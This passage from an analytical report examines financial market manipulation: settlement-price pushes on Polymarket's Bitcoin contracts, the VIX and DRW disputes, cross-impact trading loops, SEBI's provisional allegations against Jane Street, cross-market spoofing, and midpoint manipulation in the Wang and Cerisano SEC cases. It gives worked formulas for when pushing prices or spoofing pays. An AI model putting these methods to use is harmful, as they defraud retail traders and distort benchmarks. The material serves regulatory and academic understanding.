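The argument is weaker for close cycles, because the delta of a threshold contract near even odds grows sharply as time runs out. Bitcoin's median move over five minutes was 6.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent). If its moves are normally distributed with that median size, a $1 contract at even odds with ten seconds left gains or loses about as much from a small price move as $2,200 of Bitcoin. Hedging 1,350 such contracts would take about $3 million, more than the average late order flow in the large-push cycles, so a burst of hedging at the end would not be strange in itself.

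But a careful hedger would have needed several hundred thousand dollars of Bitcoin earlier in a close cycle, and no such hedge appears in the order flow. At 99 cents, the same calculation gives a hedge of only about $200,000. Hedging may well have added to late trading in close cycles, especially once something else had moved the price towards the threshold, but it is a poor explanation for the upsets of near-certain favourites.

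The price reversal does not show which of the two explanations is correct. A hedge is not based on new information about Bitcoin either, so its effect on the price should also fade.

### What the wallets gained

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so the study could calculate the profit of each of about 243,000 wallets. It classed a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five large-push cycles and made a total of at least $2,000 on them. The 821 wallets that qualified made $8.2 million in those cycles and about $90,000 in all other cycles. Market makers lost $0.6 million in the large-push cycles, and everyone else, mostly retail traders, lost $7.6 million.

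These profits cover only the Polymarket contracts and leave out fees. The data don't link wallets to Binance orders, so the study can't show who pushed the price or what that cost. The push probably cost little. If $1.7 million of Bitcoin purchases raised the price by 5 basis points and the rise then faded completely, the formula gives a loss of about $425 before fees, compared with the $5,096 that the chosen wallets together made per large-push cycle.

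A more serious problem is that the study chose the wallets by the gains it then reported. Suppose 10,000 traders have no edge, and their total results vary by luck around zero with a standard deviation of $1,000. About 228 of them will gain more than $2,000, and their gains will total about $540,000. Calling them manipulators would mistake luck for skill, since their results in other cycles, which played no part in the choice, would average zero.

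The 821 wallets show the same pattern, with large gains in the cycles used to choose them and almost none in other cycles. Both manipulation and the selection method would produce this pattern, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. The method also partly explains why everyone else lost money. Gains and losses on the contracts sum to zero, so when a group of winners is removed, the remaining traders must have lost money as a group.

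Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a wallet could pass the filter by luck, and they report that the results hold under different thresholds. But lucky wallets could pass any threshold based on profit. A better test would choose wallets by their gains in half of the large-push cycles and measure their profits in the other half. Without such a test, $8.2 million probably overstates the lasting advantage of those 821 wallets, though by how much is unclear. The figure also excludes manipulators who lost money or made less than $2,000. The changes in order flow and win rates are stronger evidence because they do not depend on the choice of wallets.

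### The fifteen-minute contract

Polymarket launched a fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract with the same settlement rule in October 2025. Before the five-minute contract existed, order flow at its closes rose by only about 7% in the last ten seconds. The size of price moves did not detectably change, and there was no added reversal. Dai and colleagues conclude that a longer contract largely removes manipulation. In their model, each further round of trading gives the price more chance to move away from the threshold, so fewer contracts are still undecided when a manipulator could push the price.

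That reasoning explains why close finishes become rarer, but not why a manipulator would choose not to push the price when the finish is close. The cost of crossing a gap, cg²/λ, does not depend on when the contract began, and the manipulator in the model always pushes when the price is near the threshold at the end, however long the contract has run. Yet before February 2026, late order flow in fifteen-minute contracts was only about 27% higher in close finishes than in others.

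Later data from the same study suggest a different explanation. Once the five-minute contract was trading, both contracts settled together every fifteen minutes. In the 132 cycles when only the fifteen-minute contract was close, late order flow was about three times as high as when neither was close, and the price reversal was larger. Traders may have learned to push the settlement price on five-minute contracts and then applied the method to fifteen-minute ones. A longer contract gives them fewer opportunities to do this, but there is little evidence that it stops them from using the ones that remain.

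### Averaging the settlement price

In August 2026 Polymarket replaced single prices with averages, first over 30 seconds for the five-minute contract and then, from 14 August, over 60 seconds. An average weakens a late push twice over. If the push affects only a fraction w of the window, it moves the settlement price by wλq instead of λq, and for an ordinary contract the profit becomes:

net profit = wλQq − cλq²

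The most profitable purchase falls to wQ/(2c), and the maximum profit falls to w²λQ²/(4c), which is w² times the original. For a push in the last ten seconds of a 60-second window, w = 1/6, so the maximum profit is 1/36 of the original. The trader with futures on 100,000 Arden shares would make about $1,390 instead of $50,000. With a threshold contract, the trader must move the price six times as far to shift the average by the same amount, so crossing a 10-cent gap costs $18,000 instead of $500.

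The trader can do better by spreading the push over the window. Suppose each push fades after ten seconds, so that holding the price up for a minute takes six pushes. Together they cost six times as much as one push and raise the average by the full λq. The maximum profit is one-sixth of the original, or about $8,330 in the Arden example, and crossing the 10-cent gap costs $3,000. If a push lasted the whole minute, a trader could buy at the start of the window and averaging would offer no protection. How well averaging protects the benchmark therefore depends on how quickly other traders bring the price back.

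To see what happened on Polymarket, Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the 79 days after it (14 August to 31 October). The rise in late order flow relative to 2025 fell from 30% to 13%, and price moves in the last ten seconds were no longer unusually large. Late order flow had been about 3.3 times as high in close cycles as in others before the change, but the study found no clear difference afterwards. Some order flow moved to earlier parts of the 60-second window. If manipulators were spreading their pushes across the window, this earlier flow should have been concentrated in close cycles, but it was not.

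Upsets after large pushes also became rare. In the 79 days before the change, the underdog won 27% of the time after a large push against a favourite priced at 90 cents or more, compared with 0.7% in normal cycles. After the change, it won 2.5% of the time after such a push, compared with 2.0% in normal cycles. The post-change figures use the odds 60 seconds before the close, when the averaging window opens.

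The study also chose a new group of 921 wallets by their gains before the change and followed them afterwards. Their profits in large-push cycles fell from $7.4 million to $8,000. Part of that fall would have happened without the change, because traders chosen for past gains, which are partly luck, usually do worse in the next period. Only 323 of the wallets were still trading, and some of the others may have left for unrelated reasons. The drop in profits overstates the effect of averaging, perhaps greatly.

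The change in order flow is better evidence, though it has two complications. Averaging also reduces the hedging market makers need to do in the last ten seconds, because five-sixths of the settlement price is already known by then. Hedging would therefore have declined along with manipulation. Bloomberg also reported on the study on 15 July, two weeks before Polymarket announced the change, and the attention may have deterred some traders.

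By the same fixed cut-off, cycles with large late pushes fell from 10.3% of cycles before the change to 6.2% after it. If the pushes after the change had nothing to do with the contract, more than half of the cycles that the study had called manipulated may have been ordinary trading. The upsets suggest that many of the rest were not ordinary trading.

### Choosing a benchmark rule

Polymarket's average gives every second the same weight, however much Bitcoin is traded in it. Some short-term contracts instead use a volume-weighted average, which gives larger trades more weight. Dai and colleagues note that CME Group's hourly event contracts settle on such an average over the last 30 seconds or the last minute, depending on the exchange. A manipulator's own trades then count towards the weights, but so do the trades of everyone who trades against the manipulator.

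Duffie and Dworczak (2021), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, studied how to compute a benchmark from the transactions of traders who profit from moving it. They found that volume weighting is the best of the linear, unbiased rules if the administrator cannot detect order splitting. If a rule limited the weight of each large trade, a manipulator could avoid the limit by splitting a large trade into many small ones.

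A settlement price can also come from a closing auction, which combines many traders' orders into one price. Nasdaq's new binary options on the Nasdaq-100 index, which pay a fixed sum if the index meets a stated condition, settle on the exchange's closing auction. Dai and colleagues expect this to be hard to manipulate. They may well be right for a large index, but a manipulator knows exactly when to trade because the auction happens at a fixed time.

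### Disputes over the VIX and swap futures

The VIX is an index of the stock market's expected volatility, calculated from the prices of S&P 500 options. VIX futures settle in cash at a value calculated from a special opening auction for those options. In *Manipulation in the VIX?*, Griffin and Shams (2018) found that trading in the options used in this calculation jumped at settlement, and jumped more in the options with the most influence on the result. They concluded that manipulation fit the evidence better than hedging did.

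Cboe, the exchange group that runs the index, rejected that conclusion. It argued that a trader whose VIX futures are about to expire may want to keep the same exposure to volatility, and can do so by buying the options in the index in roughly the proportions that the formula uses. That would produce a similar jump in trading at the same moment. "Replacing delta" was the same kind of defence, and in the Phillips case the messages helped to answer it. Trading volumes alone cannot resolve the VIX dispute, because the same purchase can both replace expiring exposure and raise a settlement price. Evidence of each trader's full position would help, since someone replacing exposure should keep the options after settlement, while a manipulator would have no reason to.

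The CFTC lost a case of this kind in 2018. In *CFTC v. Wilson*, it accused the trading firm DRW and its founder, Donald Wilson, of manipulating an interest-rate swap future in which the firm held a large long position. The exchange used bids to set the daily settlement price when the contract did not trade, and DRW raised that price by placing bids during the settlement window. After a trial without a jury, a federal judge in New York ruled for the defendants. He accepted that DRW believed the contract was worth more than the firm's bids, and found that the CFTC had not proved that the resulting price was artificial.

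DRW's bids raised the value of its own position, as a push trade would. But a firm that thinks a contract is underpriced wants its bid accepted, and it does not expect a loss on the purchase that it would need to cover with a gain elsewhere. Phillips, by contrast, sold $725 million at whatever price buyers offered, and hours later he told an employee that the fund would at some point have to start buying the dollars back.

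## Moving stocks or futures to profit in a linked market

In a settlement push, the trader takes the linked position before moving the price. A trader can also move the price first and take the linked position while the price is distorted. This works best when the trader moves the price in a thin market, where a modest purchase has a large effect, and takes the position in a deeper market whose prices follow the thin one.

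### Building a position at a distorted price

Suppose a trader buys Arden shares, which pushes up their price and the price of Arden's futures. The trader sells futures at the raised price, then sells the shares. After both prices fall, the trader buys back the futures for less than they sold for. Whoever bought the futures at the raised price probably thought the shares had risen because of good news.

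The push formula needs one change. The trade in shares still costs cλq², but the gain on Q futures now depends on how much of the rise carries over from one market to the other. If a fraction β carries over, then:

net profit = βλQq − cλq²

The most profitable push is βQ/(2c), and the maximum profit is β² times the profit from a future that settles directly on the pushed price. With β at 60%, the trader with futures on 100,000 Arden shares would make $18,000 instead of $50,000. Selling futures on about 167,000 shares would bring the profit back to $50,000. In a deep market, the trader can sell that many without driving the price down.

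A trader can also use the same shares twice. Buying them raises the futures price before the trader sells futures, and selling them lowers it again. If the trader sells the shares while the futures are settling, the sale pushes the settlement price down.

### A loop through two markets

This calculation leaves out one effect. When the trader sells futures, the share price falls too, so the shares fetch less. To include it, list the effect of buying one unit in each market on both prices. The resulting grid is the impact matrix, Λ. Here it is for Arden, with invented numbers and futures counted by the share:

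| | Effect of buying one share | Effect of buying a future on one share |
|---|---|---|
| On the share price | Λ11 = $0.000010 | Λ12 = $0.000002 |
| On the futures price | Λ21 = $0.000006 | Λ22 = $0.000004 |

Λ11 and Λ22 are ordinary price impact, and the other two entries are cross-impact. Assume now that impact is permanent, so a price stays where trading has left it. A round trip in one market alone then breaks even before the spread and fees, because the trader's sales retrace the path of the purchases. A round trip through both markets may not break even:

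| Trade | Average price | Share price afterwards | Futures price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 100,000 shares | $100.50 | $101.00 | $101.20 |
| Sell futures on 200,000 shares | $100.80 | $100.60 | $100.40 |
| Sell 100,000 shares | $100.10 | $99.60 | $99.80 |
| Buy back the futures | $100.20 | $100.00 | $100.60 |

The trader loses $40,000 on the shares and gains $120,000 on the futures, and both prices end where they began. If both cross-impacts were $0.000004, the gain and the loss would each be $80,000, so the trader would break even.

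The general rule comes from drawing the trader's holdings as a point on a chart, with shares (x1) on the horizontal axis and futures (x2) on the vertical axis. A round trip is a closed loop on this chart. At each point, the next share costs Λ11x1 + Λ12x2 more than it did at the start, and the next future costs Λ21x1 + Λ22x2 more. Adding these amounts around the loop cancels the Λ11 and Λ22 terms, because each holding returns to zero. The sum of x1 over the futures trades is the area A that the loop encloses, and the sum of x2 over the share trades is −A, if the loop runs anticlockwise. That gives:

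cost = (Λ21 − Λ12)A

If the cross-impacts differ, the loop makes money in one direction and loses it in the other. The Arden trader went clockwise around a 100,000 by 200,000 rectangle, which gives $0.000004 × 20 billion, or $80,000.

The profit grows with the loop's area, while the cost of crossing the spread grows with the number of shares and futures. At two cents a unit, the spread takes $6,000 of the $80,000 profit. If the trader bought 1,000 shares and sold futures on 2,000, the loop would earn $8 and the spread would cost $60. The trader would break even with 7,500 shares and futures on 15,000.

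Schneider and Lillo (2016), in *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage*, calculated the same cost for a triangular loop, following an earlier observation by Huberman and Stanzl. They then extended the result to impact that fades gradually. If a trader completes the loop quickly enough, prices are almost the same as if impact were permanent, so unequal cross-impacts still allow a profit.

Equal cross-impacts are necessary but not sufficient to rule out such profits. A trader who buys shares and sells futures at the same time gets a discount on the shares, because selling the futures pulls the share price down. Schneider and Lillo show that this discount can outweigh the trader's own impact if cross-impact exceeds the square root of Λ11 × Λ22, which is about $0.0000063 for Arden. A loop can also be profitable if cross-impact fades much faster than ordinary impact.

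A loop requires no linked position at the start and no settlement date. A learning agent that trades both instruments in a simulator with unequal cross-impacts could therefore learn the loop from profit alone. The inequality might just be an error in the simulator.

### Cross-impact in Italian government bonds

Schneider and Lillo looked for unequal cross-impacts among 33 Italian government bonds on MOT, an electronic market for retail investors, over 194 trading days in 2014 and 2015. Government bonds suit this test because bonds from the same issuer are close substitutes and their prices move almost together.

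Within two seconds of a trade, its effect on the prices of other bonds (cross-impact) was roughly a tenth of its effect on the price of the traded bond. Much of this cross-impact came from traders who were buying or selling several bonds at once. When Schneider and Lillo kept only trades with no other bond trade within a few seconds, the effect on the traded bond halved and cross-impact fell by a factor of five to ten.

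They tested all 528 pairs of bonds for unequal cross-impact and, depending on the method, found it in 11% to 16% of pairs (roughly 58 to 86) at the 5% significance level. About 26 pairs would be expected by chance alone, so some of the inequalities are probably real, although tests on pairs that share a bond are not independent.

For the six pairs with the most consistent evidence, the estimated profit from the triangular loop was about 0.01% of the cost of the spread with three quick trades of average size. Stretching the loop over 100 trades raised the estimate to about 0.5%.

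Ordinary trades in these bonds are therefore far smaller than the break-even size. Larger trades would enclose a larger area, but there is little reason to expect the gain to grow as the formula implies, because impact in these bonds grew less than proportionally with trade size and a very large trader would use up the waiting orders. The loop result is most useful as a check on models and simulators. In real markets, pushing a price is more likely to be profitable when it raises the value of a large linked position, or when most traders in the deeper market watch the thin one without trading in it.

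### SEBI's account of 17 January 2024

In an interim order of July 2025, SEBI alleged that Jane Street exploited a link of that second kind in India. The findings are provisional, and Jane Street denies them. SEBI examined 17 January 2024 in most detail. Weekly options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks, expired that day, and the index opened about 3% down after poor results from HDFC Bank.

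SEBI divides the day into two parts. Between 9:15 and 11:47, Jane Street bought ₹4,370 crore of the banks' shares and single-stock futures, a little over $500 million (a crore is ten million). It was by far the largest net buyer, and in almost every stock except HDFC Bank it accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading. Meanwhile, it bought puts and sold calls on the index, which added bearish exposure equivalent to selling ₹32,115 crore of the index, 7.3 times the amount it bought in shares and futures.

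From 11:49 until the close, Jane Street sold ₹5,372 crore of shares and futures, including futures on the index. These sales reversed the morning's purchases and exceeded them by about ₹1,000 crore. The index closed at 46,064, more than 1,100 points below its level at 9:22. By SEBI's figures, Jane Street lost ₹61.6 crore on shares and futures and made ₹734.9 crore on Bank Nifty options.

SEBI argues that the morning purchases held the index up while Jane Street sold calls and bought puts at favourable prices, and that the afternoon sales pushed it down as the options expired. Turnover in the options, measured by delta, was 353 times turnover in the 12 stocks. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the largest stocks.

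In terms of the impact matrix, SEBI describes cross-impact that runs mainly from stocks to options. Most option traders priced their options from the index and never traded the stocks, so Jane Street could take a large bearish position in options without driving down the prices of the shares it was buying. Its option trades probably still had some effect on share prices, since professional dealers on the other side would have hedged by selling stocks.

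The purchases would not have needed to move the index far to recover the loss on shares and futures. That loss, ₹61.6 crore, is 0.19% of ₹32,115 crore. If the purchases kept the index about 90 points too high, on average, while Jane Street built its option position, the better option prices would have covered all of it.

The push may not have earned all of the ₹734.9 crore, because anyone who held the same options without trading the stocks would also have profited from whatever part of the fall would have happened anyway. SEBI's total for unlawful gains, about ₹4,843 crore, seems not to exclude that part of the profit. Option profits on the 18 Bank Nifty days in the order come to ₹4,474 crore, over nine-tenths of that total, so SEBI appears to have counted them in full.

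SEBI's findings also depend on which days it examined. It ranked Jane Street's trading days between January 2023 and March 2025 by profits in Bank Nifty options, took the top 30 and kept the 19 that were expiry days. After examining these minute by minute, it kept 17 and added one from an earlier review. It found the two-part pattern on 15 of the 18 days, with option profits of ₹3,914 crore and losses on shares and futures of ₹199.7 crore.

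SEBI says it based its conclusions on trading patterns, not profits. But picking days by their profits has the same flaw as picking Polymarket wallets by their gains. A fairer test would include every expiry day on which Jane Street bought stocks in the morning and sold them later, even if the options lost money that day.

SEBI's table of profits for the whole period has the same split between segments:

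| Segment | Jane Street's profit or loss, January 2023 to March 2025 (₹ crore) |
|---|---|
| Index options | 43,289 |
| Stock options | 900 |
| Stock futures | −7,208 |
| Index futures | −191 |
| Shares | −288 |
| Total | 36,502 |

These figures cover all the group's trading on the exchange, mostly on days about which SEBI makes no allegation. An arbitrageur's record could look much the same, so the table is weak evidence of manipulation. But it does show how misleading a single company's record could be. The group's Indian company made almost the entire loss on shares, while its Singapore company made about ₹31,400 crore on index options. Indian rules bar foreign portfolio investors from buying and selling shares within a day, and SEBI notes that the group used the Indian company to do so.

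### Whether arbitrage explains the trades

Tiwari reports in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* that Jane Street says its trades were conventional index arbitrage. The directions of the morning trades fit that account. By put-call parity, selling a call and buying a put at the same strike amounts to selling the index. If the options imply a higher price for the index than the stocks do, an arbitrageur buys the stocks and sells the index through options, as Jane Street did.

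Selling the stocks later the same day fits as well, since the options expired that afternoon.

An arbitrageur would have matched ₹4,370 crore of purchases with about the same amount of bearish options. But more than six-sevenths of the option exposure that Jane Street added that morning was not matched by purchases. The excess was a bet that the index would fall, unless the group held offsetting positions elsewhere.

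Jane Street had also told SEBI, in an August 2024 letter that SEBI quotes, that its trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta" or "manage overall delta". This explains its morning trades better than its afternoon trades. A trader with a large bearish option position reduces its risk by buying stocks and increases it by selling them. Yet Jane Street began selling at 11:49, when its options were equivalent to a sale of more than ₹39,000 crore of the index. Its bearish exposure then grew to ₹46,621 crore by 13:53. Some of that growth may have come from the fall in the index, which raises the absolute delta of puts.

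It is legal to bet that stocks will fall, or to sell them because one expects a fall. But a trader who expected a fall at 9:15 had no obvious reason to buy ₹4,370 crore of bank stocks first. Jane Street's best answer would be a record of its whole position through the day, showing what each trade offset.

### What SEBI's price-impact measure counts

To show that Jane Street moved prices, SEBI compared the price of each of the firm's trades with the price of the trade just before it, then added up the differences. ICICI Bank's shares fell from ₹994.20 to ₹987.75 during the morning. The differences for Jane Street's purchases of those shares totaled +₹1,652.85, and SEBI assigned the remaining −₹1,659.30 to everyone else.

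Taken literally, these numbers imply that ICICI Bank's shares would have fallen well below zero without Jane Street. The whole index would also have fallen below zero. It opened at 46,574, and SEBI's calculation attributes a morning impact of +49,048 points to Jane Street and −49,194 to the rest of the market.

The totals are so large because the measure counts the spread repeatedly. Suppose Arden's best bid is $99.99 and its best ask is $100.01. One trader buys a share at $100.01, another sells a share at $99.99, and they repeat this 1,000 times. Each purchase is two cents above the previous trade and each sale is two cents below it. The buyer's total impact is +$20 and the seller's is −$20, though the bid and ask have not moved.

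Something similar probably happened with ICICI Bank shares. Jane Street made 34,673 purchases that morning, about three-quarters of them at the last traded price. Another 7,512 were above it by an average of 24 paise, or 0.025% of the share price. Such small increases add up to a very large total if other traders keep selling at the lower price in between.

The measure also matches the index poorly from minute to minute. SEBI published it for the six largest stocks over the first eight minutes of trading, when the index rose about 600 points and Jane Street bought ₹572 crore of these stocks and their futures. In the first minute, the index rose 240 points and Jane Street's impacts on the six stocks added up to about ₹41. In the eighth minute, the impacts added up to about ₹300, the most in any minute, but the index rose only 8 points. Over the fifth and sixth minutes, the index gained more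 than 80 points with almost no measured impact from Jane Street.

The purchases may still have had an effect. Heavy buying can stop a price from falling, in which case the chart would show no rise. The measure does show that Jane Street often paid more than the last price, which is consistent with trying to push the price up, but an arbitrageur hurrying to catch a price gap would do the same.

SEBI needs a counterfactual, an estimate of where the index would have been without Jane Street's trades. One approach would be to use ordinary days to estimate how far a purchase of a given size moves each stock and how quickly the effect fades, then apply the result to 17 January. Buying up to a quarter of everything traded in most of the index's stocks probably moved the index. Whether it moved by nearer 20 points or 200 matters a great deal to the case, and adding up upticks cannot show which.

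### The closing-price pattern

SEBI alleges a different pattern, which it calls "extended marking the close", on three other expiry days. It says Jane Street traded heavily in one direction in the last hour or so while holding a large option position about to settle, rather than buying stocks in the morning to sell later. This is a settlement push of the kind described earlier, but with many stocks instead of one. Bank Nifty options settle on volume-weighted average prices from the last half-hour of trading.

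According to SEBI's order, Jane Street sold about ₹2,800 crore of shares and futures between 14:30 and 15:30 on 10 July 2024. Only ₹163 crore of that was in the banks' shares, whose prices determine the settlement value. The rest was in futures on the banks (₹1,901 crore) and on the index (₹736 crore). Jane Street accounted for 37% to 39% of trading in each of the stock futures it sold. If these sales lowered the settlement value, they did so mostly through cross-impact, as arbitrageurs and dealers brought the shares into line with the futures.

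Over the same hour, its bearish option exposure grew from ₹27,225 crore to ₹44,154 crore. At that final size, lowering the settlement value by 0.1% would be worth about ₹44 crore.

SEBI's description of the day does not fit its own data well. It says the index fell sharply in the last 45 to 60 minutes, but its table of index futures trading shows a price of 52,283 when Jane Street started selling at 14:30 and 52,312 when it stopped just before the close. The price moved within a range of only about 120 points in between. Most of the stock futures also ended the hour higher. SEBI describes Jane Street's option position as roughly neutral until about 14:45, which is hard to reconcile with ₹27,225 crore of bearish exposure at 14:30.

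The sales may still have kept the index from rising further, and a trader who limits a price rise gains in the same way as one who makes the price fall. The uptick measure does not help settle whether the sales had this effect. It assigns Jane Street's sales of State Bank of India shares that hour an impact of +₹104, as if selling the stock had raised its price by an eighth. This is probably because other traders bought from Jane Street's waiting orders at prices above the last trade, and SEBI's method attributes those rises to the seller.

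SEBI also alleges that the pattern continued after a warning. In February 2025, on SEBI's instructions, the exchange told Jane Street to avoid large option positions and the trading pattern that had caused concern. SEBI says that on 15 May 2025 Jane Street held a large bullish position in expiring options on the Nifty index and, in the last two hours of trading, bought ₹4,911 crore of futures on the index's stocks and ₹2,505 crore of futures on the index. Repeating the conduct after a warning would be evidence about intent if the warning was clear.

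Jane Street disputes that its trading was manipulation. Tiwari, in *Jane Street to SAT*, reports that its counsel argued SEBI never defined a "large" position, although one of SEBI's internal reports mentioned a limit of about ₹500 crore. Counsel said Jane Street stopped trading for a few weeks, asked for clarification and resumed when none came. Counsel also argued that SEBI could not decide afterwards which part of the day counted as the close. That objection has some force against a two-hour window, because only the last half-hour sets the settlement price.

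### The earlier reviews and the appeal

In November and December 2024, before SEBI issued the order, the exchange and SEBI's own surveillance department each reviewed Jane Street's trading. Jane Street says both reviews cleared it. According to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*, the reviews reportedly found no proof that Jane Street's trades had influenced index prices to benefit its options, and recommended no further action.

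If that description is accurate, two sets of specialists looked at much the same trading and did not see what SEBI later alleged. That would weaken SEBI's claim that the pattern has no other plausible explanation, but it would not refute it, because a later team may have looked at different days or in finer detail. According to SEBI, the exchange submitted its report on 13 November 2024, and SEBI set up a new team the next month after noticing unusual volatility on expiry days. By February 2025, the exchange itself had written to Jane Street that the firm's trading appeared, on first impression, to be manipulative.

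Jane Street wants SEBI to hand over the surveillance report, its correspondence with the exchange, and order logs that identify who was on the other side of each trade. The Securities Appellate Tribunal paused SEBI's hearings in the case in September 2025 and asked SEBI to explain why it could not disclose more, according to Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*.

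SEBI replies that it has shared everything it relied on, along with more than 10 gigabytes of other data, and that Jane Street should explain its trades instead of asking for documents. SEBI's counsel told the tribunal that if Jane Street could satisfy SEBI that it had not manipulated the market, SEBI would probably withdraw the order. SEBI also considers the counterparties' identities irrelevant, because it does not accuse them of collusion.

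That last point is open to question. SEBI's theory is that Jane Street misled small investors who took their option prices from the index. Data on Jane Street's counterparties would help to test this. The theory would be weaker if most of them were professional firms that also traded the stocks, rather than individuals who traded only options, because the firms could have seen the heavy buying and would have hedged.

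Jane Street's counsel has also argued that in some instances the stocks moved against its positions. Judging by SEBI's own prices, the closing hour on 10 July 2024 may be one such case. But trading intended to move a price can still be attempted manipulation if it fails, and a price can rise even while selling slows the rise.

SEBI lifted its trading ban later in July 2025, after Jane Street placed the alleged gains in escrow. On 21 October 2026, the tribunal reserved its order on what documents SEBI must disclose (Tiwari, 2026, *Jane Street appeal*). SEBI has yet to complete its investigation and decide whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

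### Misleading orders in a linked market

A trader can sometimes use spoofing to move a linked price without making a losing trade. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that other traders mistake them for real demand. Usually, the spoofer then trades in the opposite direction in the same order book. In cross-market spoofing, the spoofer places the misleading orders in one market and makes the real trade in another.

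Suppose a trader wants to sell 20,000 Arden shares. The trader first places orders to buy futures on 50,000 shares, slightly below the highest price other buyers are bidding. Dealers see the apparent demand and raise their quotes for both the futures and the shares. The trader then sells the shares and cancels the futures orders. If the share price rises by one cent, the trader makes an extra $200.

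The main cost is the risk that someone trades against the misleading orders before the trader can cancel them. Let Q be the number of shares sold, r the rise in their price, S the size of the misleading orders, p the fraction that others fill on average, and l the loss on each unit filled. Cross-market spoofing then pays if:

Qr > pSl

If the Arden trader loses four cents on each unit filled, it makes $100 on average when others fill 5% of its futures orders and breaks even when they fill 10%. If nobody fills them, the futures account shows no trades, profit or loss, and the share account shows an ordinary sale at a slightly better price. Someone monitoring only the futures book would see the cancelled orders but not the share sale that explains them.

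*Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) found that spoofing can persist even when everyone in the market behaves strategically and could learn to ignore large orders that often disappear. In the paper's model, spoofing slows the adjustment of prices to news and raises both spreads and volatility. It is most common when the number of informed traders is moderate, which suggests it occurs most in markets with intermediate liquidity. Part of the reason is that if no orders came from informed traders, orders would carry no information and nobody would react to a false one.

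*Cross-market spoofing*, by Stenfors, Doraghi and colleagues, reports that authorities have become more active against this conduct after a decade of investigations into banks' trading outside exchanges. The National Law Review notes that regulators have publicly pursued fewer cross-market cases than single-market ones, and that cross-market manipulation has a reputation for being harder to detect.

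US Treasuries are a natural target because the futures and the bonds are close substitutes, and dealers can use the price of one to quote the other. In 2021 NatWest Markets, the trading arm of a British bank, admitted to using misleading orders in Treasury futures to benefit trades in the bonds. Stenfors (2024) lists this among a growing number of cases that span linked products. The others include a French case over Morgan Stanley's trading in European government bonds and bond futures, and a British one over Credit Suisse's trading in UK government bonds.

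NatWest's admission establishes intent, which trading records alone leave open in the Jane Street dispute. The admission does not show how far the misleading orders moved bond prices.

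## Trading on a lit exchange to benefit dark-pool orders

Some dark pools fill orders at the midpoint between the best public bid and offer. A trader with an order in one of these pools can change the price it trades at by moving either quote, and a small visible order may be enough to do that.

### Moving the midpoint with 100 shares

Suppose the best bid for a stock is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.10, so the midpoint is $10.05. A trader who wants to buy 50,000 shares in a dark pool first posts a visible order to sell 100 shares at $10.02. That order becomes the best offer and lowers the midpoint to $10.01. If hidden sellers fill the whole dark order at that price, the trader pays $500,500 instead of $502,500 and saves $2,000. The trader then cancels the visible order, and the midpoint returns to $10.05.

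The exchange's record shows an unfilled order for 100 shares, and the dark pool's shows a purchase at the midpoint, the price its rules require. Neither record shows a loss, unlike the share account in a settlement push. A monitor would have to match the two records by time and know that the same trader sent both orders to see the connection.

Somebody may buy the 100 shares before the trader cancels. That ends the push until the trader posts another order, but the fill costs the trader very little. Even if a fill were certain, the loss would outweigh the $2,000 only if it exceeded $20 a share, twice the price of the stock.

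A lack of willing sellers is a bigger obstacle. The pool may hold fewer than 50,000 shares for sale, and a hidden seller with a minimum price of $10.04 will not trade at $10.01.

The spread also limits the gain. A sell order priced at the bid would trade at once, so the trader can lower the offer only to a cent above the bid, and the midpoint falls by less than half the spread. If the spread is one cent, no whole-cent price fits inside it, and the method fails unless other traders move their quotes in response. The scheme therefore suits thinly traded stocks and quiet hours, when spreads tend to be wider.

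### Two SEC cases

In June 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Mingran Wang, a Californian day trader who also ran a hedge fund. The SEC's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that he moved quotes by placing visible orders through one broker and traded at the altered prices through another. He allegedly targeted thinly traded American depositary receipts, US securities that represent shares in foreign companies.

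On 23 January 2023, the best offer for receipts of the Japanese company Mabuchi Motor was $7.38. In 27 seconds, Wang allegedly posted and cancelled eight orders to sell 100 shares each, lowering the best offer to $7.04 and the midpoint to $6.86. He left a ninth order open and bought 4,400 shares at $6.865 to $6.87 through an account in his wife's name. The next day he allegedly used buy orders to raise the bid from $6.65 to as much as $7.00, and sold all the shares at midpoints of $7.15 and $7.205.

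The SEC puts his profit for the two days at about $1,270. A small part of that probably did not come from the visible orders. The midpoint before he began was $7.03 on the first day, if the bid was $6.68 throughout that day, and $7.075 on the second. Buying 4,400 shares at the first price and selling them at the second would have made about $200.

The complaint alleges the same pattern in more than 150 securities over three years, for a total of about $1.3 million. It does not name the venues that filled Wang's purchases, so the case documents trading at a manipulated midpoint but not necessarily in a dark pool. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ and SEC Bring Parallel Spoofing Actions Against Fund Founder* (2026), Wang pleaded guilty to one count of securities fraud and agreed to forfeit more than $1.3 million. He faced up to five years in prison, with sentencing scheduled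 for 30 September 2026. He also settled the civil case. The SEC (2026) reported that the court would set any payments later.

In a second case, filed in August 2026, hidden execution was part of the alleged design. The SEC's *Complaint* (2026) accuses Frank Cerisano, a trader in Las Vegas, of sending visible orders to exchanges from "helper" accounts and making his real trades from "winner" accounts at retail brokers. Those brokers, or the trading firms they used, often filled his orders themselves. Orders filled this way never appeared in public quotes and could not move the midpoint against him.

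Cerisano traded mostly before and after regular hours. On the evening of 10 January 2025, an exchange-traded fund had a bid of $61.58 and an offer of $62.04, a spread of 46 cents compared with about one cent during the day. He allegedly entered nine sell orders for a total of 5,600 shares, which lowered the offer to $61.65, and bought 15,700 shares through another broker at an average of $61.67. Within minutes he pushed the bid up to $61.87 and sold the shares at an average of $61.85. The SEC calculates a profit of $2,884. The midpoint was almost the same before each push ($61.81 and $61.805), so the profit did not come from ordinary price changes.

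Before that, Cerisano had placed both kinds of order through one account. His broker noticed within a day or so, warned him repeatedly and closed the account in May 2021. He later asked the firm to reopen it and restrict him so that he could "only bid or offer but not both". The SEC says he wanted another account for the split scheme. The restriction would have prevented the pattern the broker knew how to detect, but he could still have placed the opposite orders elsewhere.

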